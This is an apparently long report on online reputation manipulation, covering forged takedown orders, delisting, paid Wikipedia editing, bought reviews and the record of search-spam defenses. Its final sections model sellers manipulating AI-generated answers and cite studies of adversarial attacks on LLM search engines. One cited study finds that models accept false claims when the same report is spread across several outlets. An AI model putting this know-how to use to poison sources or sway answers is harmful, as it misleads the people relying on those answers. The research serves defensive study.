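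Some clients may not have known what they were buying. The Volokh Conspiracy's *CBS News Story on Forged Court Orders Aimed at Vanishing Posts* quotes a question about a $7,500 contract to remove certain links. The same links had appeared in a fake court order under the client's name. Lumen (2017) reported that the attorney general of Texas sued a California company in 2017, accusing it of making a business of falsified orders.

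Forged court orders are easier to expose than flattering articles, because anyone can ask the court whether it issued them. Techdirt (2017) describes how Volokh checked an order that a man had sent to Google to hide coverage of his conviction. The court had never issued it, and the man said it was only a proposed order. The Lumen database made many of these checks possible. In Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*, Volokh says he needed its case numbers to find the court files. Forgers also risk criminal penalties, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases* describes two convictions.

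The same check works for other public records. A regulator keeps its own list of the penalties it has imposed, so a company cannot erase the record of a fine by publishing a false account of it. The check does not work for opinions, which have no official copy. It also fails when the lawsuit was a sham, because the court did issue the order, so an investigator has to find out whether the defendant exists.

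### The right to delisting

Europeans can lawfully have some pages hidden from search results. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Google Spain case that people can ask a search engine to delist results about them. The search engine must remove links that are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", unless the public interest weighs against it. Google hides the page only in searches for the person's name, on its European sites and for users in the requester's country. The page stays online, and people can still find it by searching for the event it describes.

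Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports that the company had received 1,728,375 delisting requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses by 16 February 2025. It had delisted 51.3% of the addresses on which it had made a decision. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports nearly 24,200 requests from Poland in 2025, up from about 13,800 in 2024, with roughly half approved.

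Many requests make a strong case for the right to be forgotten. Search Engine Watch's *Right to Be Forgotten* mentions a rape victim in Germany whose name, when searched, brought up a newspaper article about the crime. Google delisted that article. It also delisted a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions, because it saw no public interest in keeping the link after so long. Since January 2016 Google has counted over 53,000 requests from minors. These people have no power over the newspaper or blog that published the material, and publishing more about themselves would only draw attention to it.

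Google refuses many requests to remove links to damaging information about people. It kept the links to reports of a Swiss financial professional's arrest and conviction, and most of the links about a Belgian who had served a sentence for sexually abusing minors. Private individuals made about 91% of removal requests after January 2016, and politicians and officials made under 2%.

Professionals are nevertheless heavy users of the system. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, by researchers at Google, found that 1,000 requesters had made 16% of requests. Fortune (2018) reported that many of the most frequent requesters were law firms and reputation management services. A law firm may be acting for a victim. Eliminalia also described its work as helping clients with a "right to be forgotten", and some of those clients may have had a fair complaint, including a pilot who was accused of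 working with drug cartels before prosecutors dropped all the charges.

Delisting does nothing about errors in a chatbot's trained-in knowledge, and some people have sued the developers over false statements instead.

### Paid editing on Wikipedia

Clients who cannot hide a story can try to change the account of it in an influential source. Wikipedia is an obvious target because search engines, journalists and AI developers reuse its text, so one altered sentence can reach people who never open the article.

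In October 2013 Wikipedia's volunteers exposed a large network of accounts and blocked more than 250 of them. The accounts were linked to Wiki-PR, an American firm that wrote and edited articles for paying clients. The firm's chief executive, Jordan French, told The Washington Times (2013) that it did "paid editing and not paid advocacy", and that real people ran all the accounts. He admitted that its editors had sometimes misjudged whether a client was notable enough for an article. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, then sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter (RTTNews, *Wikipedia pulls up Wiki-PR for unauthorized editing*).

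Since June 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required anyone paid for editing to disclose their employer, client and any other relevant affiliation. This allows a company to ask openly for an error to be corrected, and it gives volunteers a clear reason to block editors who hide their clients. But the foundation usually can't see who is paying an editor.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, from January 2026, describes how the public relations firm Portland Communications hired a middleman to edit Wikipedia because the site's editors had caught the firm before. Six former employees described work for Qatar, which wanted criticism of its human rights record to be less prominent. The edits qualified negative coverage or placed it below more favorable material, and obscured references to a terrorist-financing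 case that involved Qatari businessmen. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau.

Because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, the Bureau could examine the edits as well as the employees' accounts. Readers elsewhere don't see that history. Alberto Fittarelli of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab points out in the lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that small edits are persuasive because people hardly notice them, and that they are very hard to undo once others have picked them up. If volunteers restore a sentence after a year, copies made during that year may still carry the client's version.

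### Bought reviews

Sellers can buy product reviews in bulk. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed this trade directly for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021). *Marketing Science* published the study in 2022, but the figures here are from the 2021 version.

Sellers on Amazon recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer would search Amazon for the product, buy it, wait about ten days, post a five-star review and receive a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a cash payment averaging $6.24. Researchers found about 23 such groups active on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each. Their assistants picked posts from these groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and identified roughly 1,500 products. The researchers then tracked the products' reviews, ratings and sales ranks on Amazon.

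A seller can make money from this even if each fake review brings in very few real customers. For a product with price $P$ and production cost $m$, the number of extra sales that pays for one review is

$$\frac{m + P(t+c)}{P(1-c)-m}$$

where $t$ is sales tax and PayPal's fee, together about 9.5% of the price, and $c$ is Amazon's commission, often 8%. The top line is what the seller loses on the refunded purchase, and the bottom line is the profit on a real one. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, the review costs about $19.40 and each real sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales. If it costs $20 to make, the seller needs about eight. Fake reviews are therefore most attractive to sellers whose products are cheap to make for their price. Attacking a rival this way costs more, because the attacker has to pay the rival's full price for every bad review.

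After recruitment began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, but fell back within two to four weeks. Sales also rose, although many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

To isolate the effect of fake reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around that time, and so gained almost no reviews, with products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Fake reviews improved the second group's sales rank by about 31% relative to the first. (The paper's text gives 45.5%, but its logarithmic coefficient of −0.375 converts to 31%.) About half of this difference arose because the first group's ranks got worse, while the second group's improved by about 16%.

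The comparison group is small, and the deletion coincided with the start of the pandemic, when Americans' shopping changed abruptly. The researchers adjusted for weekly changes common to all products. When they repeated the analysis as if the deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation.

When sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruitment began, more than 20% of ratings were one-star two months after it ended. These findings are evidence against some economists' argument that fake reviews could be harmless if good new products used them to get noticed. Some angry buyers may have been trying to lower an inflated average, but that also suggests they felt cheated.

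Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of these products. It was fairly good at choosing which to delete, but took more than 100 days on average, while the typical recruitment campaign lasted six days. The "Verified Purchase" label, which confirms that a reviewer bought the product through Amazon, was little help to shoppers. It appeared on 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of the rest, because the paid reviewers had bought the products.

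## Which defenses against search spam worked

As with bought reviews on Amazon, a defense against search spam can remove a huge number of pages and barely affect the people behind them, if the pages earn enough before they disappear or cost little to replace. The most useful studies therefore follow manipulators' rankings, sales or bank accounts for months after a defense takes effect. The most detailed of these used data from 2010 to 2014 and concern counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies, so they are a better guide to crime than to ordinary promotion.

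### Spreading trust from a vetted seed

Search engines in the early 2000s employed people to look for spam, which was slow and expensive. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a way to make a few human judgments go much further. They had noticed that good pages seldom link to spam. If an expert vouches for a page, the pages it links to are probably good too, and so, with less certainty, are the pages that those link to. The method, TrustRank, works as follows:

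1. Run PageRank with every link reversed. Pages from which a surfer can reach many others get high scores, which makes them useful starting points.
2. Ask an expert to inspect the highest-scoring pages and pick out the good ones, the seeds.
3. Divide a total trust of 1 equally among the seeds, and give every other page zero.
4. Let each page pass 85% of its trust along its links, in equal parts, and return the remaining 15% of the total to the seeds.
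5. Repeat the fourth step about 20 times, by which point the order of the pages has settled.

The trust of page $i$ is then

$$t_i = c\sum_{j \to i}\frac{t_j}{\text{out}(j)} + (1-c)\,d_i$$

where $c$ is 0.85 and $d_i$ is the page's share of the starting trust. This is the PageRank formula with a different last term, so that only the seeds get a score merely for existing. A thousand farm pages that no trusted page leads to therefore have nothing to pass on. A farm can still multiply any trust that reaches it from outside, so one careless link from a good site is valuable.

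In the researchers' example, pages 1 to 4 are good and pages 5 to 7 are spam. The expert inspects pages 2, 4 and 5, and accepts 2 and 4 as seeds. Page 2 gets the highest score, 0.18. Page 1 gets zero, although it is good, because no page links to it. Page 5 is spam but gets 0.13, slightly more than the good page 3, because page 4 links to it.

Gyöngyi and colleagues ran a realistic test on AltaVista's 2003 index. Reversing the links at first turned up a lot of spam, because spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large human-compiled list of websites, with all its outgoing links. The researchers discarded sites that no major web directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest and kept 178 as seeds. Each seed was run by an identifiable organization, such as a university, company or government body.

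They then judged a sample of sites by hand and found 613 good sites and 135 spam sites. When they divided the index into 20 tiers by TrustRank, the top five contained almost no spam. Under ordinary PageRank, even the second tier had a good deal of spam, and spam made up half of the ninth and tenth tiers. Spam sites from PageRank's second tier fell seven tiers on average under TrustRank, while most good sites stayed about where they were.

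TrustRank was much less useful further down its ranking. In its top ten tiers, 86% of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Those tiers also left out 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so the method could not distinguish the good ones from the bad.

One of the researchers judged both the seeds and the test sites, which may have biased the results a little. A bigger limitation is that the spammers of 2003 were not trying to beat TrustRank. If they had been, they would presumably have looked for links from trusted sites, and they already knew several ways to get them, including blog comments and expired domains.

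### Ignoring links and punishing them

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN agreed in January 2005 to support the nofollow tag, which blog and forum software can add automatically to any link that a visitor posts. Tagged links no longer pass on a score, which deals with one of TrustRank's weak points. But posting costs spammers almost nothing, so they have little reason to check which sites use the tag. Eliminalia's fake news sites were still getting links from a student message board in 2022.

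Nofollow also leaves the spam post itself in place, and a post on a well-known forum can appear in search results even if its links pass no score to other sites. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, found that spam posts on blogs and forums made up 7% of Google's results for drug-related searches between late 2010 and 2013.

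Google's Penguin update of April 2012 was harsher, because it lowered the ranking of sites that had manipulative links pointing to them. This made buying links riskier, but it also meant that a company could hurt a competitor by buying thousands of obviously bad links to the competitor's site. Google had no reliable way to tell who had paid for a link.

In September 2016 Google changed Penguin so that it mostly discounted bad links instead of demoting the whole site. Anyone who buys such links to sabotage a rival now wastes the money, and may even help the rival if Google misses some. But the change also weakened deterrence, because a seller caught buying links to its own site loses only what it paid for them and may as well try again.

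Manual penalties still provide some deterrent. Google's staff can demote or remove a site after reviewing it, as they did with BMW and J.C. Penney. They can also weigh the circumstances, which helps when a site's owner says somebody else bought the links. But staff can inspect only a tiny part of the web, and both companies soon regained their places in the search results.

### Nearly four years of poisoned drug searches

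Leontiadis and colleagues ran 218 drug-related searches on Google from April 2010 to September 2013, mostly to study how criminals used hacked sites to send people to unlicensed pharmacies. The criminals would make a respectable site, such as a university's, rank for drug names. The site then forwarded visitors who came from a drug search to the pharmacy, often through an intermediary site known as a traffic broker. Anyone who typed in the address saw the normal site, so its owner could easily miss the intrusion.

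From November 2010 onward, 39% of the results forwarded visitors in this way, and 0.2% were licensed pharmacies. Hacked sites were the largest group even for innocent searches such as "prozac side effects", so the problem also affected people who weren't looking for illegal drugs.

The study covers Google's Panda update of February 2011. Within a month, the share of results that forwarded visitors had fallen by 2.3%, apparently in percentage points, and spam on blogs and forums had fallen by 2.7%. But the forwarding share rose by 15.5% between April and June. Google had aimed Panda mainly at content farms, so these figures are weak evidence of whether it achieved its purpose. They suggest that a general test of quality is weak against spam on hacked sites that are otherwise good.

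The forwarding share rose by 9.9% while Google phased in its next change, even though that change should have hurt the trick more directly. When someone clicked on a result, the browser told the site what the person had searched for, and hacked sites used this to decide whom to forward. Google gradually removed the search words between October 2011 and March 2012. It had announced the change well in advance for the sake of honest sites that relied on the information, and this gave the attackers time to prepare.

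Forwarding started to decline only around early 2013, after Firefox, Safari and Chrome had switched to encrypted search, which hid the search words in most desktop browsers. Leontiadis and colleagues think the switch is a plausible cause but could not establish it. The decline may not have helped searchers much, because direct listings of unlicensed pharmacies became more common whenever forwarding became rarer. Some attackers had also moved to methods that the researchers' software missed, though probably too few to account for the whole decline.

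Hacked sites also disappeared from the results faster, because their owners repaired them or Google demoted them. The median time they stayed in the results fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013. Over roughly the same period, the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four before falling somewhat. Attackers seem to have compensated by hacking more sites. They may also have changed targets. University sites were the slowest to recover in 2010, but by mid-2011 they were no slower than average, and .org sites were slower.

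The traffic brokers came under much less pressure. Half of them survived for at least 86 days, compared with 34 days for hacked sites. Only seven hosting networks regularly carried more than ten brokers a day. One of these, an American cloud company, apparently removed its brokers in 2013, and some moved to a Dutch network. The researchers concluded that hosting companies would have to act together while search engines demoted the hacked sites.

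### Counterfeit handbags

A fall in rankings matters to a criminal only if it reduces sales, which outsiders can rarely see. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) estimated sales of counterfeit luxury goods. A copy of a $2,400 handbag could cost $20 to make and sell for $250. When they searched Google for "cheap louis vuitton", seven of the ten results led to counterfeits.

From November 2013 to July 2014, researchers collected the top 100 results every day for 1,600 search terms connected with 16 brands or types of product. They counted 2.7 million results that led to stores selling counterfeit goods. These results pointed to 27,000 "doorway" sites, most of them hacked, which sent shoppers to about 7,500 stores. The stores numbered their orders in sequence, so the researchers could place two test orders a week apart and estimate how many other orders had come in between.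 This method overestimates sales because the stores assigned order numbers before customers paid.

Search rankings and orders rose and fell together in all four spam campaigns that the researchers examined closely. In December 2013, the largest campaign lost most of its places in the top 100 results. Orders at its stores soon dropped, and the stores then stopped processing payments. Google may have demoted the doorways, or the people running the campaign may have given up for some other reason. Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014 but kept hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady, so pushing spam off the first page may not be enough to reduce orders.

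Google also put the label "This site may be hacked" on some results, but on only 2.5% of those that led to counterfeits. It usually labelled only a site's front page, though criminals had often altered the inner pages. Labelling every bad result from the sites Google already knew about would still have covered less than 4%. The labels appeared, on average, between 13 and 32 days after a doorway first did, and shoppers could still click through.

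The brands' own defense was to get court orders to seize stores' domain names. Two firms working for the brands seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years. During their eight-month study, Wang and colleagues saw these firms seize only 290 stores, or 3.9% of the total, typically after the stores had been open for about two months. A new domain cost a few dollars and took minutes to set up, while the legal process to seize one cost 50 to 100 times as much. To spread that cost, brands usually waited and seized domains in large batches.

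The sellers had spare domains ready. After 187 of the 290 seizures, they pointed their doorways to a new store. They did this within one or two weeks on average, depending on which firm had acted, and one campaign switched within 24 hours. A fake Chanel store moved before its old domain was seized, so the court order closed an address that its doorways no longer used.

Counterfeit sellers also adapted to Google's detection software. Search engines had begun checking for pages that redirected visitors, so the sellers instead covered the doorway page with a frame that filled the browser window and contained the store. To detect this, a search engine has to run the page's scripts and draw the page as a browser would, which takes a lot of computing power for billions of pages.

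For an earlier study, *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked sites that sent searchers to scams such as fake antivirus software. The network was fairly small and its sites changed little over time, which the researchers took as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it. So the defenses in these years may have had weak results partly because defenders rarely used them.

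Wang and colleagues recommend acting against whole campaigns. They identified 52 campaigns that accounted for 58% of the bad results. Their software used similarities in the pages' code to tell which campaign a page belonged to, and it was right for 87% of the pages they had already identified by hand. Tang and colleagues used a related idea to find accounts in the Chinese network of paid articles. They flagged accounts that promoted several clients, shared copied titles, or wrote about the same client within a day of each other. In a check of 72 accounts, 92% of the flagged accounts belonged to the network, and 92% of the accounts in the network were flagged. Neither study tested what happens when a search engine or platform removes a whole campaign at once.

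### Cutting off card payments

A counterfeiter can replace a domain in minutes, but it also needs a bank to process its customers' credit card payments, and few banks want such clients. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brands took action against those banks. Some of these researchers had found in 2011 that three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in spam email. The organizations selling these goods also paid people to bring in customers through search spam, so losing a bank would hurt both kinds of advertising.

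A complaint starts with a test purchase. The card transaction identifies the seller's bank, and the brand reports it to Visa or MasterCard. The card network then tells the bank to deal with the seller or face a fine. In 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeits and raised the fines. Payment providers commonly held back 10% of revenue from sellers in risky trades for three to six months as a reserve, so a seller whose account closed might lose hundreds of thousands of dollars. The seller might also need weeks to find another bank.

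The researchers tried to place 676 orders over two years with 40 sales organizations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. They also had details of about 170 complaints by brands. In November 2011 a large software manufacturer began complaining systematically about the accounts used to sell copies of its products. The software sellers, who had relied on four banks, spread out across eleven new ones, refusals became common, and card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. Drug brands pursued complaints less carefully and had less effect, although some sales organizations closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

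The complaints probably caused most of the collapse in software sales, but a Latvian bank that handled some of the payments failed at about the same time. The study also covers only Visa cards. Some of the refusals may have come from sellers who recognized the researchers as investigators, which would make the damage look greater than it was.

Some payment processors soon tried to block investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through, using fraud-detection software and shared blacklists (McCoy, 2016). An investigator who cannot complete a purchase cannot identify the bank, and so has no basis for a complaint.

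Krebs on Security (2012) took the payment research as a sign that well-known brands could do more against counterfeiters than tougher anti-piracy laws would. That may be true, but targeting payments doesn't help against a supplement maker that pays for flattering listicles, because the maker sells a legal product and has an ordinary bank account. The counterfeit handbag trade looks more vulnerable, since three banks handled all the payments when Wang and colleagues bought goods from 16 stores.

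### What honest sites pay

Most of these defenses also hurt some people who have done nothing wrong. TrustRank gives a low score to a good site that few others link to, which affects almost any new business. Seizing a hacked doorway would take the domain away from the victim of the hack, which is one reason brands usually targeted the stores instead.

Attackers could read Google's early notice about removing search words as easily as anyone else, which shows why a search company might prefer to keep its ranking signals secret. But secrecy also harms honest site owners. If their site suddenly drops in the rankings, they cannot tell what to fix or whether the company made a mistake.

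The rules Google announced in March 2024 make this harder because they depend on judgments about purpose. One forbids "scaled content abuse", meaning large numbers of pages that exist mainly to manipulate rankings and do little for readers. It applies whether a person or a machine wrote the pages, so Google doesn't have to prove that a language model wrote them. Another forbids "site reputation abuse", in which an outside company publishes pages on a well-known site, such as in a rented section of a magazine, to benefit from the site's ranking.

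News publishers earn money from commercial partners' pages, and some say the second rule punishes a legitimate business. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting publishers' sites under this rule for carrying such pages. The investigation falls under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. The rule may well protect readers, but Google also competes with publishers for advertising budgets, so it has an interest in which pages the rule penalizes.

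Payment complaints hurt sellers more than any other defense that researchers measured over time. The others mostly made spam more expensive for a while.

| Defense | Effect | Durability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRank | Almost no spam in the top tiers, little help lower down | Unknown, because spammers had not yet reacted to it | One test on a 2003 index |
| Nofollow | Visitors' links pass on no score | Spam posts continue and can rank themselves | Indirect |
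| Panda, against hacked sites | Small drop in forwarding results | A few months | Before-and-after comparison, on spam that was not its main target |
| Discounting bad links | No reward for sabotaging a rival, but weaker deterrence | Probably good | Reasoning about incentives |
| Manual penalties | Sharp loss of ranking | Famous companies soon recovered | Individual cases |
| Demoting a campaign's pages | Orders fell along with rankings | Poor if the pages stay in the top 100 | Correlation in four campaigns |
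| "Hacked" labels | Covered 2.5% of bad results | Sellers had weeks before a label appeared | Eight months of daily searches |
| Faster cleanup of hacked sites | Median life fell by about half | Attackers hacked more sites | Nearly four years of searches |
| Domain seizure | Closed 3.9% of stores | Most sellers reopened within one or two weeks | Daily searches and court records |
| Payment complaints | Card sales of counterfeit software collapsed, with less effect on drugs | Weeks to replace a bank, until sellers learned to block test purchases | Two years of test purchases |

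## What economic models and the search record predict for AI answers

Like a counterfeiter, a seller who wants to influence AI answers has to weigh the likely profit against the costs and risks. Planting a page pays when

$$p \times v \times d > c + qF$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the page changes the answers, $v$ is the extra profit per day while they are changed, and $d$ is the number of days before somebody removes the page or the answers change back. The cost of writing and publishing the page is $c$, the chance of getting caught is $q$, and the resulting loss is $F$.

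Suppose a supplement maker pays $300 for a listicle (all numbers here are invented). The listicle has a 20% chance of changing the answers and would earn $50 a day for 100 days if it did, so the expected earnings are $1,000. There is also a 5% chance of a $4,000 penalty, which is an expected loss of $200. After subtracting that loss and the $300 fee, the expected profit is $500.

| Defense | Term it changes | Expected profit |
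|---|---|---|
| None | | $500 |
| Text filter that halves the chance of success | $p$ falls to 10% | $0 |
| Warning label that halves sales | $v$ falls to $25 | $0 |
| Removal after 30 days | $d$ falls to 30 | −$200 |
| Account checks that add $600 per page | $c$ rises to $900 | −$100 |
| Better investigation | $q$ rises to 20% | −$100 |
| Cutting off the seller's card payments | $v$ falls to zero | −$500 |

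These results depend heavily on the price of the listicle. If a language model writes the text and the maker posts it on a free forum from a throwaway account, the cost might be $20, and the maker loses nothing if the forum deletes the account. Even if a filter halves the chance of success and the post is removed after 30 days, it would bring in an expected $150.

Automatic editing also seems good enough to raise a text's ranking. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025), students competed to get short texts ranked first by a research search engine, without knowing that some of their rivals were versions of GPT-4o. The two AI editors gained 5% and 10% of the greatest possible rise in rank per round, while the students they faced lost 1% and gained 3%, respectively. The experiment used only 15 queries, and the researchers told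 the AI to stay close to the original text, an instruction that a dishonest seller could leave out.

### Publishers competing for rank

The sum treats each seller separately, but one seller's chance of success depends on what the others publish. Moshe Tennenholtz, Oren Kurland and colleagues at the Technion in Israel have studied this competition for about a decade. Search engines traditionally rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant, which is the best policy if the pages never change. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) showed that this policy can be a poor one once publishers change what they publish in response to the ranking.

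Suppose a page covers liver supplements and a rare drug interaction that no other page describes. If it ranks badly for "liver supplement", the publisher may delete the section on the interaction to make the page more focused. Anyone who later searches for the interaction finds nothing. In the mathematical model, the search engine knows how relevant each page is, and only the top page earns anything. Ranking by relevance is then best for users if every page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well. Otherwise, it can be worse than a ranking with some randomness, such as one that sometimes swaps two similarly relevant pages to favor the one that covers more topics.

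Real publishers don't know the ranking rule, but they can see which pages have ranked highly. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, report that publishers therefore tend to copy those pages, both in theory and in contests between students. The theory assumes that a page's score rises with some feature, such as the number of times it uses a word, up to a peak and then falls. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), copying pages that ranked highly is then an equilibrium for publishers who don't know where the peak is and want to limit how much they could regret their choice. Kurland and Tennenholtz point out that a false claim on a highly ranked page could spread this way. If AI systems start citing ranked lists of products, the theory predicts more ranked lists, whether or not shoppers find them useful.

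### Publishers competing for citations

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to systems that write an answer and cite sources. In its model, each publisher wants credit in the answer but is penalized for moving away from what it originally wrote. The answer combines the documents closest to the question with the AI model's own knowledge. Competition is less predictable than in ordinary search because publishers' edits change the answer they are trying to match.

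Whether the competition ever settles depends on how the platform assigns credit. If the document closest to the answer gets all of it, a tiny edit can win or lose everything, and almost none of the researchers' simulations with five publishers settled under this rule. Competition always settles if credit rises linearly with a document's relative closeness to the answer and the system uses every publisher's document. It may not settle if the system retrieves only some of them, as web search tools do.

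Users don't necessarily benefit from stability. In the simulations, giving all the credit to one document usually produced more relevant answers and citations, even though publishers never stopped editing. Answers became less relevant as publishers' documents were given more weight relative to the AI model's own knowledge, but this partly follows from the assumption that the model's knowledge was right on average. Relevance also measured only closeness to the question, so a false claim about liver tablets would score as well as a true one if both were on topic.

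### Manipulation as a prisoner's dilemma

If all sellers manipulate AI answers, they may end up worse off than if none had. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, saw this when they asked Bing and Perplexity to choose between fictitious products. Each seller gained by attacking, whether or not its rivals did, but all were worse off once everyone attacked, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Milder tactics may also cancel out. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) cites research in which the gains from rewriting pages shrank when several pages used the same strategies.

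Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, asked when sellers who meet repeatedly would hold back. Two sellers offer interchangeable products and share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs $c$, now measured as a share of that market, and wins the whole market with probability $p$. If both attacks succeed, users lose trust and the sellers split a market worth only $\beta$. Each seller can see afterwards whether the other attacked. The first seller's payoffs are:

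| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller holds back** | $\frac{1}{2}$ | $\frac{1-p}{2}$ |
| **Seller attacks** | $\frac{1+p}{2} - c$ | $\frac{1-(1-\beta)p^2}{2} - c$ |

With $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a seller earns 0.65 by attacking a rival that holds back, compared with 0.5 if neither attacks. If both attack, each gets 0.325. If a single attack leads the rival to attack forever after, holding back is worthwhile when

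$$\delta \ge \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

where $\delta$ is how much a seller values next period's profit compared with this period's. Here the threshold is 0.46. If the cost of an attack falls to 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.74. With milder retaliation, where the rival attacks once and then stops, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.96. Cheap text therefore makes restraint much harder to sustain.

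Retaliation is also a less credible threat in a crowded market. Under Hu's payoffs, the first of $N$ sellers to attack gains $p(1-1/N) - c$. With ten sellers and the same numbers as before, the gain is 0.35 of the market, on top of a fair share of 0.1. Hu argues that restraint becomes easier once many sellers are attacking, because each attacker has less to gain. This result is hard to rely on, because the formula behind it gives every attacker a winner's share even when its own attack fails.

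### When partial defenses backfire

In Hu's model, a defense that makes attacks less successful can lead to more of them. Suppose an attack costs 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, both sellers hold back, because attacking each other would ruin the market. A defense that cuts the success rate to 55% makes mutual attacks less destructive, so attacking becomes profitable. The sellers hold back again only if the success rate falls below about 38%.

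A defense can also achieve nothing if attackers can choose how strong an attack to make. With these numbers, the most profitable attack succeeds about 56% of the time, so a filter that caps the success rate at 60% does not affect it. Weak attacks that cost almost nothing can be profitable even if they rarely succeed.

However, backfiring and futility depend on different assumptions. Attackers who can choose a weaker attack could have done so before the platform introduced its filter, so the filter cannot make attacking more attractive to them. At worst, it leaves attacking as attractive as before. A defense can backfire only if sellers must accept the success rate it allows and had been holding back for fear of one another.

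That fear seems unlikely to be widespread. A seller who finds a flattering listicle about a rival usually cannot tell who paid for it, and Hu acknowledges that restraint is most likely when sellers have perfect information. The available estimates don't settle the matter. Hu took success rates from earlier experiments, which found 95–100% for some direct attacks and at most about 25% for attacks through other websites. Estimated costs range from 0.00015 to 0.45 of the profit at stake. At the bottom of that range, cost hardly matters, while at the top, an attack is profitable only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. A more robust lesson is that platforms should raise the cost of attacks and penalize failed attempts, as well as block what they can.

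Another reason for platforms to be cautious with filters is that features that can help a manipulator get cited, such as statistics, quotations and clear headings, can also help readers. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, modeled a platform that penalizes such features. The more closely the features are correlated with useful content, the more the penalty hurts good pages and the weaker the best penalty becomes. Past a certain point, the platform does best with no penalty.

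They also propose rewarding pages for making checkable facts more prominent. In their simulations, this beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12 percentage points on a combined score for resisting manipulation and keeping answers useful. But their method checks facts only against an earlier version of the same page, so a page that included the invented clinical trial from the start would earn a reward for mentioning it more prominently.

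### Why copies mislead

An AI system that finds the same claim on five websites may have found five independent sources or five copies of one. Suppose a careful reader starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new supplement protects the liver. Each favorable report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports multiply the odds by $3^5$, or 243, which raises them to 243 to 9, a probability of 96%.

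Five copies of one report contain no more evidence than one copy, so the odds rise only to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A reader who counted each copy as separate evidence would be 96% sure, even though all five came from a single press release.

Many reports are neither independent nor exact copies, such as reviews by different writers who relied on the same data. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. They count as three reports if their errors are independent, about 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if they are exact copies. Telling an AI model to count each source once is therefore correct only for copies. The instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when the reports were copies and made them worse when the reports were independent.

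Some AI models treat copies of a report as extra evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested several models on news reports that made false claims about invented people. When two small models were given three identical reports from different outlets instead of a single report, the share of false claims they accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. More copies did not raise acceptance further, and at ten copies it had fallen to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims. Spreading a claim across several sites may therefore help a manipulator more than repeating it many times.

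Rewording a repeated claim may also make it more persuasive. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased repetition could persuade AI models more than distinct documents did. Rewording also defeats the simplest check for copying, which is to look for similar text. Metales and colleagues' software for doing this recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A platform can't treat copying alone as a sign of fraud, because honest publishers often do it. In a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, about 19% closely matched an article from another outlet.

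### Five predictions

The calculations and the history of search spam together suggest what to expect if AI answers reward manipulation as search rankings did.

1. Effort will move to whatever signal is cheapest to forge, as it moved from words to links in search. If AI systems are swayed by several pages that agree, sellers will fake agreement, since rewording one claim for five sites now costs very little. Heavy spending on link farms would count against this prediction.
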